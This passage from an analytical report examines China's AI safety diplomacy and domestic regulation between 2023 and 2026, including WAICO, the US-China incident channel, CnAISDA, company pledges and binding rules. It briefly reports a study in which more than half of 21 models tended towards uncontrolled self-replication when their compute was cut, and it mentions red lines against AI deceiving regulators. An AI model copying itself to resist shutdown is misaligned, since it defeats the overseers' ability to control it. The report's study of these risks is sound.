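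China still engages with the UN on AI governance. In the Action Plan, it supported a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on the subject, and the dialogue first met in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's signing ceremony. Magliveras expects that any rules WAICO writes could later become a starting point for UN rules. As a separate organisation, WAICO probably gives China more say over the agenda than it would have in a UN body that includes the United States.

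Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference the next day. He called for early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). He also called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar complaint about American restrictions. He gave no figures for safety, but promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

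Specialists focused on different aspects of that week's events. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said Xi's reference to loss of control was his first known mention of that risk specifically in AI, but she was unsure whether he meant the term as Western safety researchers do. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw WAICO as an attempt to compete with the United States over governance and draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She wanted to see a broader range of members before calling it a success.

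CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) contains conflicting views on whether WAICO is a rule-making body at all. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 thought it would make state control of information seem normal, as officials trained there carried Chinese ideas into other institutions. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thought that treating it mainly as a rule-maker "might be the wrong starting point". She saw it mostly as a container for projects that China already ran with individual countries, and thought Chinese norms were more likely to spread through the use of Chinese models than through documents. The agreement's list of functions supports Blablová's reading so far, though WAICO is too new to have produced much evidence.

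### The channel with Washington, 2026

After 2024 the United States and China held no formal talks on AI risk for well over a year. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in autumn 2025, and Xi also raised AI at a regional summit there. Concordia AI took this as a sign that talks were possible, in *AI Safety in China #23*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. China's announcement gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted to keep powerful models out of the hands of "non-state actors", while China's ambassador spoke more broadly of checking the brakes before setting off.

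Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but ten weeks later Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, still described the dialogue as upcoming. Officials discussed AI alongside trade just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

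*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and said that both sides had agreed to use that name. China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported.

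The incident channel could become the most demanding commitment in this record, since China might one day have to tell its main rival about an accident in a Chinese laboratory. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

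American analysts disagree about what such talks can achieve. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argued that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Sheehan agreed that the United States should walk away if China only wanted to trade safety promises for chips. But he thought officials who discuss a risk in detail soon learn whether the other side has thought seriously about it. What they learn would be better evidence than a signed agreement, though only the participants would have it.

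Also in November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They and ten companies committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Neither China nor the United States signed. Most countries stayed out, so China's choice to do so is much weaker evidence than its refusal in Seoul.

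### Safety and access

China's initiatives abroad came to focus mostly on access and development, even as its leaders talked more about safety. China gave the developing world a resolution, a group at the UN, training places and finally an organisation. On catastrophic risk, it mostly signed general statements, and in Seoul it declined to sign the one that would have led to common thresholds. The exceptions are the nuclear statement and the incident channel, which China agreed directly with the United States.

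This pattern is consistent with more than one motive. A government would have signed at Bletchley whether it feared losing control of AI or only wanted a role in the talks. The refusal in Seoul suggests reluctance to let others set the limits, which is compatible with real fear of the technology. WAICO looks more like a search for influence and markets, though a worried government might also want other countries to depend on its models if it trusted its own safeguards more than theirs. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, linked the change in tone to Chinese models getting closer to the frontier. In her view, this gave Beijing a reason to show foreign audiences that it shared their concerns, but she left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

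Choices that require sacrifices from Chinese companies or officials would distinguish these motives, but few of the agreements China has signed abroad require such sacrifices. Sheehan expects both governments to make the most important decisions at home.

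## Rival explanations, tested against what China did at home

Four explanations of China's turn are in circulation, and each makes a different prediction about domestic policy.

Sheehan makes the best case that Chinese leaders learned to worry about AI from scientists, though he leaves the question open. He points out that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and that official statements grew stronger after some of the most respected academics began to warn of extreme risks. If this explanation is right, we should expect officials to eventually make developers test for dangerous abilities, even when testing slows development.

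Diplomatic interest is a less flattering explanation. On this view, China wanted a say in the rules others were writing, influence among developing countries, and a platform for answering US export controls. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, concluded that the government supported the new institute mainly out of "aspirations for global participation". The best argument for this view is that China gave up little by engaging. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the idea of AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly out of anger at export controls, and changed its position when it saw "little downside". This explanation predicts outward-facing institutions and few new duties at home.

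Alex Colville of China Media Project argues that "safety" in Chinese policy mainly means Party control. His strongest evidence is what companies must do before launching a chatbot. He would expect binding rules to deal mostly with political content.

In a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan argue that the policy changes with the leadership's confidence. When leaders think China is behind and the economy is weak, they loosen the rules to let companies catch up, and when they feel strong, they tighten them. The best example is from 2023, when the CAC softened its rules on generative AI within months of the shock of ChatGPT. If they are right, the strictness of the rules will depend on how China rates its technology, regardless of what scientists say.

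### From the scientists to the official wording

Gao Wen, who had access to the leadership, gave an early warning in a 2021 paper. Many more scientists spoke up after ChatGPT came out. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper on extreme AI risks. They warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

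Yao also helps to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. They met in Beijing in March 2024 and drew up "red lines" that AI should never cross, including copying itself autonomously and deceiving regulators (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). That September, Yao, Xue and others called on governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness".

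Official texts soon contained similar ideas. In September 2024 TC260 listed AI that copies itself as a risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that in February 2025 a new national emergency plan put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025 Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

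Some dates cast doubt on the influence that this sequence suggests the scientists had. Premier Li Qiang talked about red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing statement, as Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) records. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, as saying that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He said this in July 2023, three months before the first of the dialogues. Xi's list also closely follows the phases of China's Emergency Response Law, which the government already applies to natural disasters and epidemics. Officials preparing for any new hazard would probably have used the same words.

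Appointments are better evidence of influence than shared phrases. Xue chaired the committee whose 2021 sentence on human control reappeared in Xi's 2023 initiative. Zhou Bowen, director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, argued in July 2024 that research urgently needed to shift towards safety. In March 2026 TC260 made him chair of its new working group on AI safety, where he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", as Concordia AI reported. TC260's priorities for that year, however, were more immediate, and included AI agents, chatbots that imitate people, and data protection.

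China's scientists also disagree about the risk. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Yao said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", while Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility. Those who are worried have kept up their foreign contacts. Yao, Xue and Zhou served in a personal capacity on the steering committee of an international scientific exchange in May 2026, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

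This history strengthens the case for learned concern as an explanation, since at least one scientist who holds that concern now oversees the drafting of standards. Party control explains that appointment less well. But the scientists' visible successes are in wording and appointments, neither of which requires companies to do anything.

### An institute for foreign partners

By early 2025 ten governments had set up AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies for reducing AI risks. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Yao and Xue are among its leading figures. Fu Ying, a former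 vice foreign minister, presented it internationally.

In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA used an address and telephone number at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Its main job was to represent China in talks with foreigners. Some of its members tested AI models, but CnAISDA itself did not.

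Some of the evidence against CnAISDA is less damning than it sounds. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seem to have wanted the role, and a coalition spared the government from choosing between them. CnAISDA's founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while France and India did not mention AI that might be hard to control when they launched their institutes. In July 2025, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, as Concordia AI noted.

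Even so, the Party had promised an oversight system in 2024. In October 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers, described CnAISDA as "more of an engagement platform". It also reported that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, had confirmed the government's backing.

The talks with Washington followed a similar pattern. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing treated the earlier AI dialogue mainly as a way to steady relations, much as it had used climate talks. According to Singer and Sheehan, the Americans sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024 while the Chinese sent mostly diplomats, and the talks stalled.

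Export controls don't easily explain China's engagement, because resentment of them initially kept China from taking part. They also made CnAISDA's work harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology and makes them wary of other contact. Once China was taking part, however, it could use each meeting to object to the controls. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that the controls were still a main grievance at the 2026 World AI Conference.

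China's actions at home best fit the explanation that it engaged abroad out of diplomatic interest. They weaken the explanation that it had learned to worry about AI risks, since a government seriously worried about its own models would want a body with the staff and authority to examine them.

### What companies promised and what they published

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu, a start-up now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to publish a framework stating which risks would make them act and at what threshold. Two more Chinese start-ups, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the time of the Paris summit. By October 2025 none of the three had kept the promise, according to AI Frontiers, which also called compliance elsewhere "patchy". The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) reports that twelve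 companies worldwide published such frameworks in 2025.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, signed a domestic version organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Singer saw a "surprising consensus" with American developers. Colville replied that ten of the 17 had contributed to a technical standard that shows what "safety" means in practice. Under the standard, developers are to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The standard covers 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values".

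Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots named none and defended the government's record. Alibaba's suggested some but added praise for official policy. The test was small, but it shows that outsiders can check whether companies follow the content rules. They have much less evidence about how companies handle catastrophic risk.

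The companies revised their pledge in July 2025 under CnAISDA's auspices, adding a promise to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". Five new companies signed, but DeepSeek was not among the signatories. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not disclose the results.

CAICT publishes test results, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that it left the companies' names off most of the earlier ones. In November 2025, CAICT reported on 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium, and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to Concordia AI.

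The most serious work came from Shanghai AI Lab, which published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Developers are meant to predict a model's abilities before they build it, test it before release, and monitor it afterwards, comparing the results with two sets of limits. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

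The lab used software from the British institute to test Chinese and foreign models, and published the results alongside the framework. In a separate study, it put 21 models in situations that might lead them to copy themselves, such as when someone was cutting their computing resources. Concordia AI reported that over half showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The lab offers its framework as an example for others, but no company has to adopt it.

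Company conduct changed somewhat in 2026. Thirteen companies signed a pledge on the safety of AI agents in February. By October, Concordia AI had reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance, and steps to curb the use of Kimi models for hacking. But its monitoring early in the year had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, gave DeepSeek a failing grade, though it also failed America's xAI and France's Mistral. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs treat safety as a matter of compliance.

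Companies that treat safety this way will do what their regulator checks, and so far it has mostly checked content. This supports Colville's account. The evidence up to the end of 2025 counts against the idea that concern had spread from the scientists to the companies, and the changes of 2026 restore only a little support for it. The missing frameworks are weaker evidence about the state, because it had not asked for them.

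### Which duties were binding by the end of 2025

| Measure | Date | What it requires | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Providers of services that could sway public opinion must register and pass a security assessment | Political content, discrimination, users' rights |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | Providers must mark AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata | Deception and control of information |
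| Standard for generative AI services | In force November 2025 | Formally a recommendation, but companies must meet the CAC's standards to launch | 31 risks, with political content first |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Adopted October 2025 | Nothing new of developers; the state promises to support AI and improve risk monitoring | Development and security together |

None of these measures specifically requires developers to test whether a model could help build a weapon or escape human control. Chinese rules also apply to companies that offer AI services and exempt scientific research and the open release of models, as a group of leading Chinese legal and industry experts explained in the journal *Science*. A laboratory could therefore train and study a dangerous model without being subject to the main duties, even though a loss of control might well begin there.

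TC260's work in September 2025 shows the same divide. A week after publishing version 2.0 of its Safety Framework, which includes circuit breakers, it issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI. These sort incidents into four levels of severity, and one example of the most severe is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. Concordia AI found brief references in the guidelines to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control.

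Colville's explanation predicts this record better than any other, though rules written for political reasons can still make companies more accountable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to build on the existing system by requiring tests for catastrophic risks too.

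The confidence cycle fits the events of 2023 well. In autumn 2022 the United States had cut off China's access to advanced chips, and then ChatGPT appeared. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts how Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening at home, five years after the national AI plan. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. In April the CAC had published a draft requiring everything a model learned from or produced to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars objected openly, and the search company Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, was milder, and the economic planning agency signed it directly after the CAC. Registrations of generative AI services then rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

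In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, and controls tightened. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial officials screened the company's investors and that some of its staff had handed in their passports. But the CAC's technical standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, well before R1. The theory is also compatible with either more control or less in 2025, because confidence in technology was high but the economy was weak. Its authors more or less concede this.

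A bigger weakness of the confidence cycle is that it fits the timing of China's turn to safety poorly. China launched its global initiative and signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, when its leaders felt behind and were loosening rules at home. Worry about being shut out explains that timing better. The cycle is more useful for explaining how strict the content rules are than why China began to engage.

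### What 2026 added

New binding rules in 2026 dealt first with social harms. One rule bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. According to Concordia AI, its final text dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Measures issued in April require ethics committees to review AI work.

Officials also began to treat the best Chinese models as assets to guard. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that they met companies in July to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. They also considered making theft or leaks of the technology an offence under the National Security Law. A few weeks earlier, the United States had blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest models. China had new export controls by October, though Concordia AI concluded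 that they would not end the open release of models. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the government may later grade open-weight models by risk.

Export controls do burden Chinese companies. They could keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, but they also protect a commercial and military advantage, so they are weak evidence that the government fears catastrophe. They fit the confidence cycle well, because a government restricts exports of a technology only when it thinks others want it. Colville's account became slightly less convincing in September, when the CAC, the regulator most concerned with content, publicly warned about loss of control and AI-aided biological risks.

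A general AI law would be the clearest test. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but by late 2025 the legislature was not treating it as urgent. Legal scholars have included provisions on extreme risks in their own drafts. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the State Council to be able to suspend development of specific high-risk systems. His institute's latest proposal would require developers to monitor for catastrophic failures and take technical measures to prevent them.

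China signalled in 2025 that it would speed up its work on AI laws, regulations and ethical guidelines, as Singer and Sheehan noted. That signal alone does not favour any of the four explanations. If a general AI law eventually contains duties like those in the scholars' drafts, the learned-concern explanation will have the domestic evidence it has lacked so far.
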